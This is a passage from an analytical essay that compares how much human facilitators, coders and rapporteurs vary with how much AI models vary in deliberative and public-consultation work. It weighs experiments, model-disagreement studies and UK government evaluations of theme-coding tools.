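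### Replacing the facilitators altogether

The Finnish Citizens' Parliament tested deliberation without a human facilitator. *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, by Herne and Grönlund, reports on its 671 participants, who were recruited through a random sample of 30,000 Finns. They were randomly assigned to meet in person with a human facilitator, on Zoom with a human facilitator, or on an online platform with automated moderation. In groups of around ten, they discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes. All participants had the same briefing materials and procedures and could put questions to experts.

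Opinions moved in the same direction in all three conditions and became less polarised, with slight differences in how far they moved. Herne and Grönlund conclude that the mode of deliberation did not affect the outcome overall. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, an earlier abstract about the same experiment, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues had predicted that opinion changes would not differ between the modes. Neither conference abstract gives the size of the slight differences. Automated moderation also doesn't have to involve a language model, since simple software can manage a queue of speakers.

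The average result favours defenders of AI mediation, because if organisers can remove the human facilitator without changing where opinion goes, the facilitator did not cause the shift. But the experiment provides little evidence about how much facilitators differ. Each condition had about 220 people, or roughly 22 groups. Suppose that each group had its own facilitator, and that facilitators typically shifted their group's average support for a proposal by 3 points, some up and some down. Most of these shifts would cancel out, changing the condition's average by only about 3/√22, or 0.6 points. Facilitators could therefore matter a good deal to individual groups while the three conditions' averages stayed nearly the same.

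James Fishkin, who holds the trademark on Deliberative Polling, co-authored both the Tanzanian study and the earlier Finnish abstract. Random assignment gives researchers much less room to favour a preferred answer, but these are the two most reassuring studies of neutral facilitators discussed here, and it would be better if their teams overlapped less.

### A shared lean that comparing facilitators would miss

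Comparing facilitators with one another cannot reveal a habit that nearly all of them share, such as gently steering groups towards agreement. Laboratory groups without facilitators tend to become more extreme after a discussion, while groups in Deliberative Polls do not. Spada and Vreeland wondered whether this was because professional facilitators are trained to resolve conflict. The Finnish result counts somewhat against this explanation, because opinions also became less polarised under automated moderation, but the software could have built-in rules that encourage the same politeness.

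Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, examined whether the results of Deliberative Polls around the world tended to favour the same values. They took 65 survey statements on which participants had changed their views. Coders rated how far each statement expressed certain values, such as liberalism or cosmopolitanism (a tendency to see issues across national borders). The researchers then checked whether support had risen more for statements that expressed a given value.

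The researchers found no relation with liberalism (a correlation of 0.02). Cosmopolitan statements gained support slightly more often, with a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The evidence for a shift towards egalitarian statements was weaker still, with a correlation of 0.17. They also report a shift towards collectivist statements, with a correlation of 0.11 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.09. These numbers are inconsistent, since a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements would give a p-value of about 0.19, so this result is best set aside. Among the 25 statements about matters of fact, the correlation with cosmopolitanism rose to 0.43, but the researchers thought of this division only after seeing their first results.

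The sample also leaves out questions on which opinion did not change significantly, because the Stanford centre that runs these polls had published only those on which it did. Gastil and his co-authors say they meant to demonstrate a method as much as to report a finding.

Even a strong correlation would not show that facilitators were responsible. The briefing materials, the experts and the experience of meeting strangers from other backgrounds could all push opinion the same way. Some of the movement may also be learning, which organisers hope for, as when a briefing on how trade works leaves participants with more accurate beliefs about it. The study makes a large left-wing or right-wing drift across these polls look unlikely, but a council can't use it to estimate how far its own facilitators affect a result.

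### How far coders agree

The same study contains a rare measurement of people doing something close to theme coding. Gastil and his co-authors had two or three coders rate every statement separately, after two weeks of training on sample statements. They report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much the coders disagreed with how much they would have disagreed by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

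An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders might as well have assigned their ratings at random.

| Value that the coders rated | Number of coders | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 3 | 0.91 |
| Liberalism | 2 | 0.88 |
| Cosmopolitanism | 3 | 0.76 |
| Egalitarianism | 2 | 0.68 |
| Collectivism | 2 | 0.58 |

The range of agreement across values matters more than any single figure. With the same statements and the same period of training, coders agreed closely about sustainability and much less about collectivism. The table omits a sixth value, compassion, which the researchers set aside because the coders never reached even modest agreement on it. If two officials disagreed about what counts as "community spirit", a council couldn't so easily drop the category from its report, because it would also leave out the residents who wrote about it. Published agreement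 figures may therefore overstate how consistently people code if they cover only the categories the researchers kept.

To illustrate what an alpha of 0.58 could mean for the council's list, suppose two officials each decide whether each of the 4,000 comments mentions a certain theme, and on average they say yes to 10% of them. This is an invented example. By chance alone they would disagree on about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of the comments. With an alpha of 0.58 they would disagree on 42% as many, or about 302 comments (7.6%). With an alpha of 0.91 they would disagree on about 65.

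The effect of those 302 disagreements on the published list depends on their direction. If half go each way, both officials count 400 comments and the theme keeps its place in the ranking. If they all go one way, one official counts 249 and the other 551, and the theme could move from near the bottom of the list to near the top. The alpha is the same in both cases, so a defender who quotes low agreement between human coders has not shown that people would have produced different rankings. Each coder's counts would show directly whether the rankings differ, and they are just as easy to report.

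It's also unclear whether coders in a real consultation would agree more or less than the coders in this study did. The study's coders rated single, tidy sentences written by survey professionals, using categories the researchers had defined. Residents' comments are longer and messier, and coders often have to draw up the list of themes themselves, as the facilitators at Climate Assembly UK did. Two coders who draw up different lists may disagree far more than the figures above suggest. On the other hand, deciding whether a comment mentions parking is easier than deciding whether a sentence is collectivist.

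Training presumably helped, but the study had no untrained coders for comparison, so it can't show by how much. This is a gap in the defender's case, because the human baseline for a team with a manual and two weeks of practice may be quite different from that for officials who have to start and finish within one working week.

### How faithfully people report what others said

The Tanzanian experiment also tested how well facilitators reported their groups' opinions. After the discussions, Sandefur and his co-authors asked each facilitator to describe the group's sentiment, and compared the descriptions with the participants' answers to confidential questionnaires. The facilitators did not tend to distort the group's opinion toward their own.

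This comparison is better than most because the researchers had an independent record of what participants thought, so they could look for bias as well as disagreement. The result is encouraging for human rapporteurs, which slightly weakens any defense that relies on their being biased.

But reporting whether a group favoured exporting gas is only a small part of writing a report. A rapporteur also chooses which reasons to include, how much space to give a minority and which remarks to quote. A facilitator could correctly report that most of her group wanted to spend the money on schools and hospitals but omit the one argument that had changed several people's minds, and her report would still count as accurate in the Tanzanian comparison.

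Differences between rapporteurs may also do more damage than differences between facilitators, even if they are no larger. In an assembly with fifteen tables, the effects of facilitators who lean in different directions partly cancel out when everyone votes together. But a report has one lead writer, and nobody else's habits offset hers. Members who comment on drafts, as they did at Climate Assembly UK, can correct some of this if they notice what is missing.

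### What size to assume

The defender's claim that a different person could have produced a different result is well supported for people who lead or argue, whose effect can be large enough to reverse a fairly close vote. None of these studies gives a usable estimate of the effect when trained facilitators keep their opinions to themselves and participants answer privately. The Tanzanian and Finnish results make it unlikely that facilitators strongly influence groups in a consistent direction, but individual groups could still differ by several points.

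The one-third figure from São Tomé is therefore the wrong baseline for a citizens' assembly with professional facilitators and a secret ballot, and a defender who uses it there makes almost any model look good. A critic makes the opposite mistake by applying the Tanzanian result to a single hurried official coding 4,000 comments. The claim that people vary at least as much as models could be true of the official but false of the assembly.

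The evidence is thin for every role. The facilitator findings rest on a handful of experiments, one with students and most on a single event. The agreement figures for coders come from two or three people at a time rating 65 sentences, so they can only suggest how officials would handle residents' comments. There is one check on whether rapporteurs slant their summaries and none on what they leave out. A council could get a more relevant figure for its own theme coding by asking two of its officials to sort the same few hundred comments separately, starting without a shared list of themes.

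## Estimating how much the result depends on the model

Models are easier to compare than officials because each extra run costs little. Researchers can give the same comments to several models and compare the lists they produce. In tests so far, models have nearly always agreed on whether someone supports a proposal but often disagreed about that person's reasons.

### Four models and 1,260 comments

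In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture invited comments on a rule about what shops must stock to accept SNAP, the federal food benefit. The rule affected about 260,000 shops and 47 million recipients. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave 1,260 of the comments to four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium. For each comment, the model had to state whether the writer supported or opposed the rule and name the main argument in a word or two of its own choosing. The researchers worded the prompt five ways and ran each version once per model.

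All four models did well on stance. Their average accuracy on 150 comments that the researchers had labelled ranged from 92.7% for GPT-5.4 to 95.6% for Mistral.

For the arguments, the researchers took the theme each model had assigned most often to a comment. This gave four votes per comment, and they sorted the comments into four classes. They later repeated this with a list of 17 themes that nutrition experts had drawn up.

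| Class | Meaning | Models choose their own themes | Models use the experts' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All four models chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Binary theme split | The models chose two themes between them | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Deep theme disagreement | The models chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Stance disagreement | The models disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

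Left to choose their own themes, the models agreed on 18 comments out of 1,260.

The choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.4 produced 237 different themes on average, Gemini 232, Llama 162 and Mistral 137. The standard deviation of these averages is about 50 themes, while a single model's count typically varied by about 27 between prompts. Wording still mattered, as GPT-5.4 produced 196 themes with one prompt and 288 with another, a difference almost as large as the gap between the highest and lowest model averages. Because each prompt ran only once per model, some of that variation may be chance.

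The models also spread the comments differently over their themes. Najera and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of comments under each theme. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common themes that would produce the same H, which is about 64 for Gemini and 36 for Mistral. An official who read Mistral's output would therefore see fewer, more common concerns than one who read Gemini's, though both models were given the same comments.

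### How much of the disagreement is only wording

Some of these figures exaggerate the difference. To compare vocabularies, Najera and colleagues divided the number of labels that two runs shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.13 for two prompts given to the same model and 0.03 for two different models. But the calculation compares the exact text of the labels, so "Access" and "Accessibility" count as different themes. They acknowledge that part of the gap may come from wording alone.

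The same problem affects the classes in the table. One comment in the "deep disagreement" class received labels such as "Reduced Access", "Access Concerns", "Access" and "Food Access", and all four models recorded that its writer opposed the rule. Any of those labels preserves the writer's concern. In another comment, a convenience store worker complained that the rule ignored what her customers buy and that perishable food would spoil on the shelves. Three models labelled this comment as a burden on small businesses and Gemini labelled it "Inventory waste", so the choice of model decides which of her two arguments gets counted.

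The researchers tried to remove differences of wording from a sample of 40 comments. Software grouped 150 labels into 52 clusters by similarity of meaning, and the researchers then merged clusters by hand until 34 remained. They report that models still ended up in different clusters. However, they had no principled way to decide how similar two labels must be to count as one, and the hand-merging reduced the share of Llama's revised labels that counted as new ideas from 50% to 30%. The 78.3% figure therefore probably overestimates the disagreements that a resident would care about, and the study does not show by how much.

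Of the 1,260 comments, 475 were near-copies of nine campaign form letters, so the study contains far fewer than 1,260 separate tests of agreement. The copies also make the counts more sensitive to the model, because a model that interprets one letter differently can move all of its copies, about 53 on average, from one theme to another.

### What happens when experts supply the themes

Giving every model the same list of themes only partly solved the problem when Najera and colleagues tested it. They used the experts' list and ran each model ten times. Full agreement rose to 29.9%, but the models still disagreed on the theme of 61% of the comments. Gemini matched the human labels on 70% of the 150 test comments, GPT-5.4 on 63%, Llama on 55% and Mistral on 41%.

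These accuracy figures are the study's clearest evidence that the result depends on the model, because the ten runs separate the model's effect from chance. Each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only one to three percentage points across its runs, while the gap between Gemini and Mistral was 29 points. The ordering should also worry anyone who chooses a model by checking stance alone, because Mistral had been the most accurate of the four on stance with the open prompts.

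The accuracy figures may understate how well the models did, because only an exact match counted and several themes on the list are similar, such as "Nutrition", "Health" and the relationship between the two. The human labels also reflect one reading of the 150 comments, and a second reader might have agreed with some of the Mistral labels that were counted as wrong.

Najera and colleagues argue that the experts' list hides disagreement without resolving it. Each comment gets only one theme, so the store worker's comment can count towards cost or perishability but not both. If all four models pick cost, the table shows a consensus and her point about spoiled food is lost. The argument is persuasive for comments like hers, but a shared list also removes disagreements that were never real, such as the four phrases about access. The fall in deep disagreement from 78.3% to 12.4% combines the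 two effects, and separating them would require letting the models assign several themes to one comment.

None of this shows that models vary more than people. One human annotator wrote a label for each of the 40 sampled comments, then saw the models' labels and could revise her own. She changed 21 of the 40, more than any model did, and nine of her changes introduced ideas that had not appeared in any first-round label. That suggests a single human reading is not very stable either. But with only one annotator, the study can't measure how much people differ from each other. Two annotators might have disagreed as often as Gemini and Mistral did, or hardly at all.

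A much smaller study, Singh's (2026) bachelor's thesis *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, does include human coders. Two people and three small models picked out the values, conflicts of values and points of agreement in six invented discussions about public safety. The two coders' lists overlapped with an F1 score of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra labels. The results illustrate how the choice of measure can determine which model looks best. Gemma 2 came closest to the list on which the coders eventually agreed, while Mistral did slightly better when another language model graded the answers. Six invented discussions are too few to settle anything about real assemblies.

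### Swapping the model that runs the discussion

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave groups a different facilitator in each round because a conversation can't be rerun. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, recruited people online and put them in groups of three. In each of three rounds, a group discussed by text chat for five minutes how to divide a donation between three charities. Members privately entered their preferred split before and after the chat. The donations were real and totaled $7,200, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

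The first study had 204 participants in 68 groups. Each group worked with three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all given the same short instruction to help the group agree on a split. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, rescaled so that 100 means identical splits. Agreement rose by an average of 27.9 points with Haiku, 26.2 with Gemini and 17.3 with GPT-5 mini. If the three sets of results are treated as independent, the 10.6-point gap between Haiku and GPT-5 mini has a 95% range of roughly −1 to 22. Sixty-eight groups are therefore too few to tell whether the models were equally good at producing agreement or one was considerably better than another.

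The models' behaviour in the chat differed much more clearly. Haiku posted two messages per discussion on average, GPT-5 mini five and Gemini six. GPT-5 mini and Gemini each wrote more than 500 words in five minutes, while the three participants together wrote about 100 to 120. Participants still preferred these two models to Haiku. An organiser who switches between these models will visibly change the discussion, whether or not the switch affects what the group decides.

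### A shift that nobody was looking for

In their second study, Parisi and colleagues used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and varied its instructions. The 675 participants, in 225 groups, had one round with a facilitator that summarised their positions, one with a facilitator that stepped in when it detected a problem such as hasty agreement, and one with no facilitator. Agreement rose by 31.8 points with the first facilitator, 26.4 with the second and 28.9 with none, and neither kind of facilitation made a statistically significant difference. More than half of the groups without a facilitator ended in complete agreement, which left little room for facilitation to increase it.

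The facilitators did affect how the money was divided, however. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. These differences measure the effect of adding one model to a human conversation. A critic who quotes them as a figure for model dependence is misusing them, because they don't measure what would happen if an organiser replaced that model with another.

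The researchers suggest, based on the transcripts, that the facilitators changed how the money was divided by restating participants' proposals. In their account, someone suggests an unusual split, the facilitator repeats it as one of the options, and the group starts to bargain around it. This is plausible and fits the finding that shares shifted more for charities on which participants differed more. It fits less well with the larger shift under the problem-spotting facilitator, whose instructions did not centre on summaries.

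The result is also exploratory, because the study's planned outcome was agreement and its sample size was chosen for that outcome. Nine charities and two kinds of facilitator give 18 possible comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The reported p-value, below 0.001, would remain significant after correcting for 18 tests. But if the test counted the three members of a group as separate observations, as the Yale analysis did with its students, the p-value is too low. The shift is worth testing in a new experiment designed to detect it.

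Participants' opinions would not have revealed any of this. They preferred the rounds with a facilitator, and many explained that it made sure everyone was heard. Yet messages were no more evenly divided among members. The within-group variance in turns was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with summaries and 2.14 with the problem-spotting version. Participants also wrote slightly less, 14 messages per discussion instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The phrase may be a little harsh, since message counts don't measure whether people paid more attention to a quiet member's point. But the result is a good reason not to treat satisfaction with an AI facilitator as evidence that everybody had an equal say.

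### Why the study had no human facilitators

Parisi and colleagues give two practical reasons for leaving out human facilitators. Professionals would have cost too much at this scale, and hardly anyone hires one for a five-minute meeting, so the realistic alternative to a model is no facilitator. Both reasons are fair for staff meetings and quick committee votes, but they are weaker for a citizens' assembly, where the organisers would otherwise pay a person to sit at each table.

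Their third reason is that a fixed model removes the variation between facilitators, which makes it easier to compare instructions. This is sound as experimental design, because without that variation a study needs fewer groups to detect the effect of the instructions.

Someone weighing the defender's reply, though, needs to know how much results vary between facilitators, and the experiment can't show this because it uses only one. Any habit peculiar to Gemini 2.5 Flash is present in every facilitated group and looks like an effect of facilitation in general. Separating the two would require an experiment with several facilitators. Recruiting another thousand groups would not be enough, and neither would hiring one excellent human professional for all of them.

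Removing variation between tables has a real advantage within one assembly, since every table gets the same treatment. It doesn't answer the objection that the result depends on which model is chosen, because any tendency of that model repeats at every table and will not cancel out.

### Eighteen models summarising the same opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, the broadest comparison for written summaries. The researchers asked ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and refugees, and collected 300 written opinions on each from people in the United States. Eighteen models summarised the opinions in batches of 10 to 300, three times per batch.

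That produced too many summaries for people to grade. The researchers had 4,500 people rate a smaller set on how well each summary represented their own opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. They trained a small model on those ratings to grade the rest. Its scores correlate with human ratings at about 0.48, which is only a moderate match but much better than the roughly 0.20 of the best general-purpose model they tried.

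Average scores ran from 0.550 for a very small Qwen model to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers describe the differences as modest, but they look larger on the human raters' scale. Ratings from 1 to 5 were converted to the range from 0.25 to 0.75, so a gap of 0.072 is a little over half a point on the original scale. Much of that gap comes from including tiny models that few councils would consider. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 0.594 and 0.617.

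Summaries with similar scores can still differ in content. If one summary leaves out renters and another leaves out shopkeepers, both can represent the average person equally well. The SNAP study found the same pattern with stance and themes. A narrow range of scores therefore shows only that the models are similar in average quality.

The order in which a model receives opinions seems to have little effect on how well it represents each one. The paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but its analysis does not support that claim. The researchers gave two models up to 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and found no consistent tendency to represent opinions better near the beginning or the end of the list. This gives a council some reassurance that opinions late in the list are not neglected, but the researchers did not report whether shuffling the opinions changed what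 the summaries said.

Unusual opinions scored lower on representation with every model. The researchers used software to find the opinions that differed most in meaning from others on the same side or topic. Averaged over the ten questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower than the rest, or about 0.3 of a point out of five. For the same number of opinions picked at random, the gap was 0.001. People who believed most Americans disagreed with them also had lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives.

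Some of that shortfall is expected, because a summary has to leave things out. One of the opinions that the software flagged came from a person who used AI to help brew kombucha, and a fair summary of 1,000 replies could omit it. Another linked tariffs to public discussion of race, which a policymaker might well want to know. The study has no summaries written by people, so it does not show whether a human rapporteur would have kept more of these points. Choosing another supplier's model would barely have helped the council represent these people, since the average gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model tested.

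### When the provider changes the model

A council may also change models without deciding to. The evidence on the effects of such changes comes from other tasks, such as grading essays and screening investments, so it is a better guide to what can happen to a council's list of themes than to how much the list would change.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide whether and how much to invest in start-ups, using the same business pitch each time and changing only the founder's name and university. The audit covered four models in September 2025. When Facchini returned to it a year later, the providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was only about four-fifths as strong as before. The successors to the other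 models also preferred these founders, but to different degrees, and in one case the preference had more effect on whether the model invested than on how much.

The updates therefore changed the size of the bias but not its direction. If the same holds for consultations, the successor to a model that neglects informal writing will probably neglect it too, but the earlier estimate of how many comments are missed will be out of date. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less than they had promised.

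Changes can also come and go within weeks. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 5 every day and also asked when its training data ended. On most days the model answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August. Models are unreliable about such facts, but on those six days its comments were also 16% longer and its average score for the proposed reforms was 3.41 instead of 3.67. The researchers infer that the provider was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. An ordinary user could have discovered this only by asking the model about itself.

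*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares five pairs of older and newer models on essay marking. In every pair, severity changed by more than chance would explain. Some newer models were stricter and others more lenient, even within one provider's family of models. If an update caused a similar shift in theme coding, a council comparing this year's count of flooding complaints with last year's could mistake the effect of the update for a change in public opinion.

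Not every update matters this much. Facchini cites one study that found large changes between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Performance at recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between versions, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). In another study Facchini cites, early and late versions of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers on 18 biases in managerial decisions. A council cannot tell in advance which kind of update it will get, but if it still has last year's comments, it can run them through the new version and see which themes change.

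## Comparing people and models on the same task

Trained coders reached an alpha of 0.58 when they rated survey statements for collectivism, and four models chose the same theme for 1.4% of the comments on food shops. These figures cannot show whether people or models vary more, because the tasks, categories and measures all differ. A fair comparison would give people and models the same comments and score both in the same way. UK government departments have come closest to this in testing their theme-coding tools. In their main published result, the software agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, but much of that advantage could come from the design of the test.

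### One tool and 125 reviewers

DSIT's 2025 record describes Consult, a theme-coding tool built by the Incubator for AI, a government team. The team tested it on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about reforming health and disability benefits. In the team's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to 17 questions.

Policy staff edited and approved Consult's list of themes for each question before Consult labelled the responses. Reviewers then saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and changed any ticks that seemed wrong. Two reviewers independently checked each of 17,000 responses in the first phase, and one reviewer checked each of 70,738 in the second.

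The team compared sets of themes with the F1 score, which for two sets works out as:

F1 = 2 × shared themes ÷ (themes in the first set + themes in the second set)

Suppose Consult ticks A and B, and the reviewer ends up with A, B and C. They share two themes, so F1 is 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.8. Swapping the two sets gives the same score, so neither has to be treated as correct. The team averaged the scores over all responses, leaving out those where both sets were empty.

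| Comparison | Responses | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and reviewer (first phase) | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult and reviewer (second phase) | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |
| Consult and reviewer (after the consultation closed) | 3,400 | 73% | 0.849 |

With this many responses, chance can't explain the gap between 0.710 and 0.816. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's theme coding is at least as good as a human process.

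The reviewers' edits also changed the rankings very little. Among the 140 themes that applied to at least 5% of the responses to their question, the average theme moved by half a place. Four themes moved three places, none moved further, and on five questions the order stayed the same. This measure is more useful than an F1 score to a council that publishes a ranked list. But the team compared only Consult's ranking with the reviewers', so the study doesn't show how far two people's rankings would have differed.

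The last row of the table comes from an annex on "theme stability". The department had to start drafting themes before the consultation closed, and late responses might have raised new points. After the closing date, a reviewer therefore checked Consult's labels on 200 responses per question, and the themes still fitted. The annex's name could mislead, because the check did not involve drafting the themes again and so did not test whether a second run, or another model, would have produced the same list.

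### Why a filled-in answer scores well

The reviewers edited Consult's answer rather than coding any response from scratch, so when the team compared two reviewers, it was comparing two edited copies of the same draft.

Suppose that each reviewer leaves the draft unchanged on 73% of responses, and that the two decide independently. Both will leave it unchanged on 0.73 × 0.73, or 53%, of responses and both will change it on only 7%. Even if their changes always matched, the reviewers would agree with each other on at most 61% of responses, while each would agree with the draft on 73%. Ticks filled in by a tired official would show the same advantage if the reviewers kept them equally often.

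In the actual test, reviewers agreed on 65% of responses, more than they would have if their decisions were independent. Both probably tended to accept the draft on easy responses and change it on hard ones. This narrows the draft's lead but doesn't remove it. The draft loses only if the reviewers make the same correction more often than a given reviewer accepts a draft that the other changes.

F1 scores behave the same way. If Consult selects themes A and B, and one reviewer adds C while the other adds D, Consult scores 0.8 against each reviewer, but the reviewers score 0.67 against each other. These numbers are close to the published 0.816 and 0.710. This pattern is probably common, because reviewers in the second phase added themes 19,047 times and removed them only 6,498 times.

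Reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. They took longer over longer responses, so they were not simply clicking through, but 19 seconds leaves little time to look for a theme that nobody has ticked.

A small example from another department suggests that a human draft has the same effect. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that two of the department's researchers coded responses by hand to create a standard for testing its tool. On one question, they separately coded the same 50 responses and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. (Kappa, like alpha, corrects for agreement by chance.) To save time on two further questions, each researcher coded all the responses to one question and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work. Agreement on those questions was 0.99. The increase suggests that people seldom change an answer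 they are shown, even when a colleague wrote it, although the questions differed and each review covered only about 20 responses.

### The theme list changed between the phases

Policy experts gave further feedback on the Consult themes after the double review, so the human score of 0.710 and Consult's 0.816 are based on different versions of the list. If the revision removed confusing or overlapping themes, two reviewers would probably have agreed more often in the second phase too, but nobody measured this.

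In one case in the evaluation's annex, Consult's score roughly doubled between phases. The responses came from a campaign website that asked its own questions, such as what losing Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would mean for someone's life. In the double review, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the later single review, Consult scored about 0.86.

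The Incubator for AI takes these results together as a sign that Consult matches and may surpass the usual agreement between people. That is hard to accept, because the human score of 0.48 comes from the phase in which Consult also did badly. When all three scores came from the same phase, Consult did slightly worse than the people, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The campaign result does count against the harshest reading of the main test, that reviewers accept any labels they are given. When the labels were poor enough, reviewers changed them, often in the same way.

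A check for bias against disabled people has the same weakness as the main result. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for respondents who reported a health condition or disability and 0.815 for those who reported none. These similar scores make a large, obvious difference in quality unlikely. But if Consult missed a point that disabled people often make, and the reviewers accepted the ticks they saw, the score for disabled respondents would still be high.

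A blind test with the same results would still not answer the critic's main question, because the evaluation never swaps in a different model. Suppose a reviewer assigns themes A and B to a response, one model assigns A, B and C, and another assigns A, B and D. Each model scores 0.8 against the reviewer, but they score only 0.67 against each other. A resident whose concern is C would have it recorded only if the council bought the first model.

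### Scotland and the water industry

An earlier study, *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), tested the tool on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as injections and fillers. Six reviewers divided the responses between them and left Consult's themes unchanged on 60%. Consult's average F1 score was 0.76. Because only one reviewer read each response, the study took its human baseline from an earlier, unpublished evaluation, in which two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other. People scored slightly higher than Consult, but the comparison is weak because the two evaluations used different consultations.

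The Scottish rankings are more informative. On one question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the reviewers' edits, B led with 329 and A had 250. Makinson and colleagues count this as a small difference because no theme on that question moved more than one place. It is small if ministers read the whole list, but a minister who announced the public's leading concern would have named A before the edits and B after them. On four of the six questions, a single theme moved four or five places.

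Consult did better on the Independent Water Commission's review of the water sector. According to the UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, it scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other.

The release also makes a more striking claim, that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This gives Consult two chances to match a group and each group only one. A fairer comparison uses Consult's average agreement with a single group, which these figures place between about 60% and 69%. Consult can match both groups only on the 55% of responses where they agree, and exactly one only on the 45% where they disagree. Consult is still ahead, but by 5 to 14 points instead of 28. The release also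 says that experts spent 22 hours checking Consult's results, so filled-in answers may have helped it here as well.

### What happens when people code blind

The Department for Transport tested its tool, CAT, in a way that avoids this problem. CAT uses Google's Gemini models and assigns a theme only when most of several model runs agree on it. For 11 questions with about 9,100 responses, people coded the responses without seeing CAT's labels, and CAT's average F1 score against their coding was 0.75. For seven other questions, researchers edited CAT's labels on 720 responses, and the score was 0.93. The score was expected to be higher with edited labels, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of editing exactly because the questions differ. The department warns that editing labels risks anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

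For ten questions, the department also measured how far people agreed with one another:

| Human coders | Questions | Person and person (kappa) | CAT and person (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, coding blind | 8 | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.56 |
| Department researchers, coding blind | 1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Researchers, with CAT's labels edited for the last column | 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The first row is the best evidence for the software in any of these evaluations. On all eight questions, CAT agreed with the online workers slightly more than they agreed with one another, by 0.02 to 0.05, and filled-in answers cannot explain the difference. In the second row, by contrast, two professional researchers agreed with each other much more closely than CAT agreed with them. They compared only 50 responses, and writing the list of themes together had given them a shared understanding that CAT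 lacked. But officials who code a consultation as a team have that advantage too.

According to the evaluation, CAT generally agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. This was true for nine of the ten questions, but eight of those involved online workers and the other involved edited labels.

In the blind tests, CAT and the human coders ranked themes in a fairly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order. The correlation fell to 0.51 on the question that the two researchers had coded together, because two-thirds of the themes there were nearly tied. As in the parking and schools example, the lower figure reflects the near-ties more than the tool's performance.

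All of these scores are for matching responses to an existing list of themes. Najera and colleagues found that models differ most on a separate task, drafting the list. In the blind tests, CAT found 75% of the themes that people had listed. Half of CAT's own themes matched nothing on the human lists, either because people had missed them or left them out, or because CAT had made them up. Judging whether 75% is good requires knowing how many of the same themes a second human team would find. In the studies it reviewed, the department found no case of separate human teams drafting lists from the same responses and comparing them. The defender's claim therefore has no human baseline for this step, although the list determines which concerns anyone can count afterwards.

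### Writing a statement for the whole group

A group statement has no ticked boxes to compare, so researchers have asked participants which version they prefer. In the best-known test, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators.

Participants, usually in groups of five, each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts candidate statements and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election, using a voting rule that prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. In the full procedure, participants then rank a set of statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to draft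 and select again.

The comparison with human mediators involved 439 people in 75 groups of six. The 5,734 participants in the paper's abstract are the total for all of the experiments. The researchers picked one member of each group at random to be the mediator, trained that person to write group statements and promised a "generous financial bonus" for each statement that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine.

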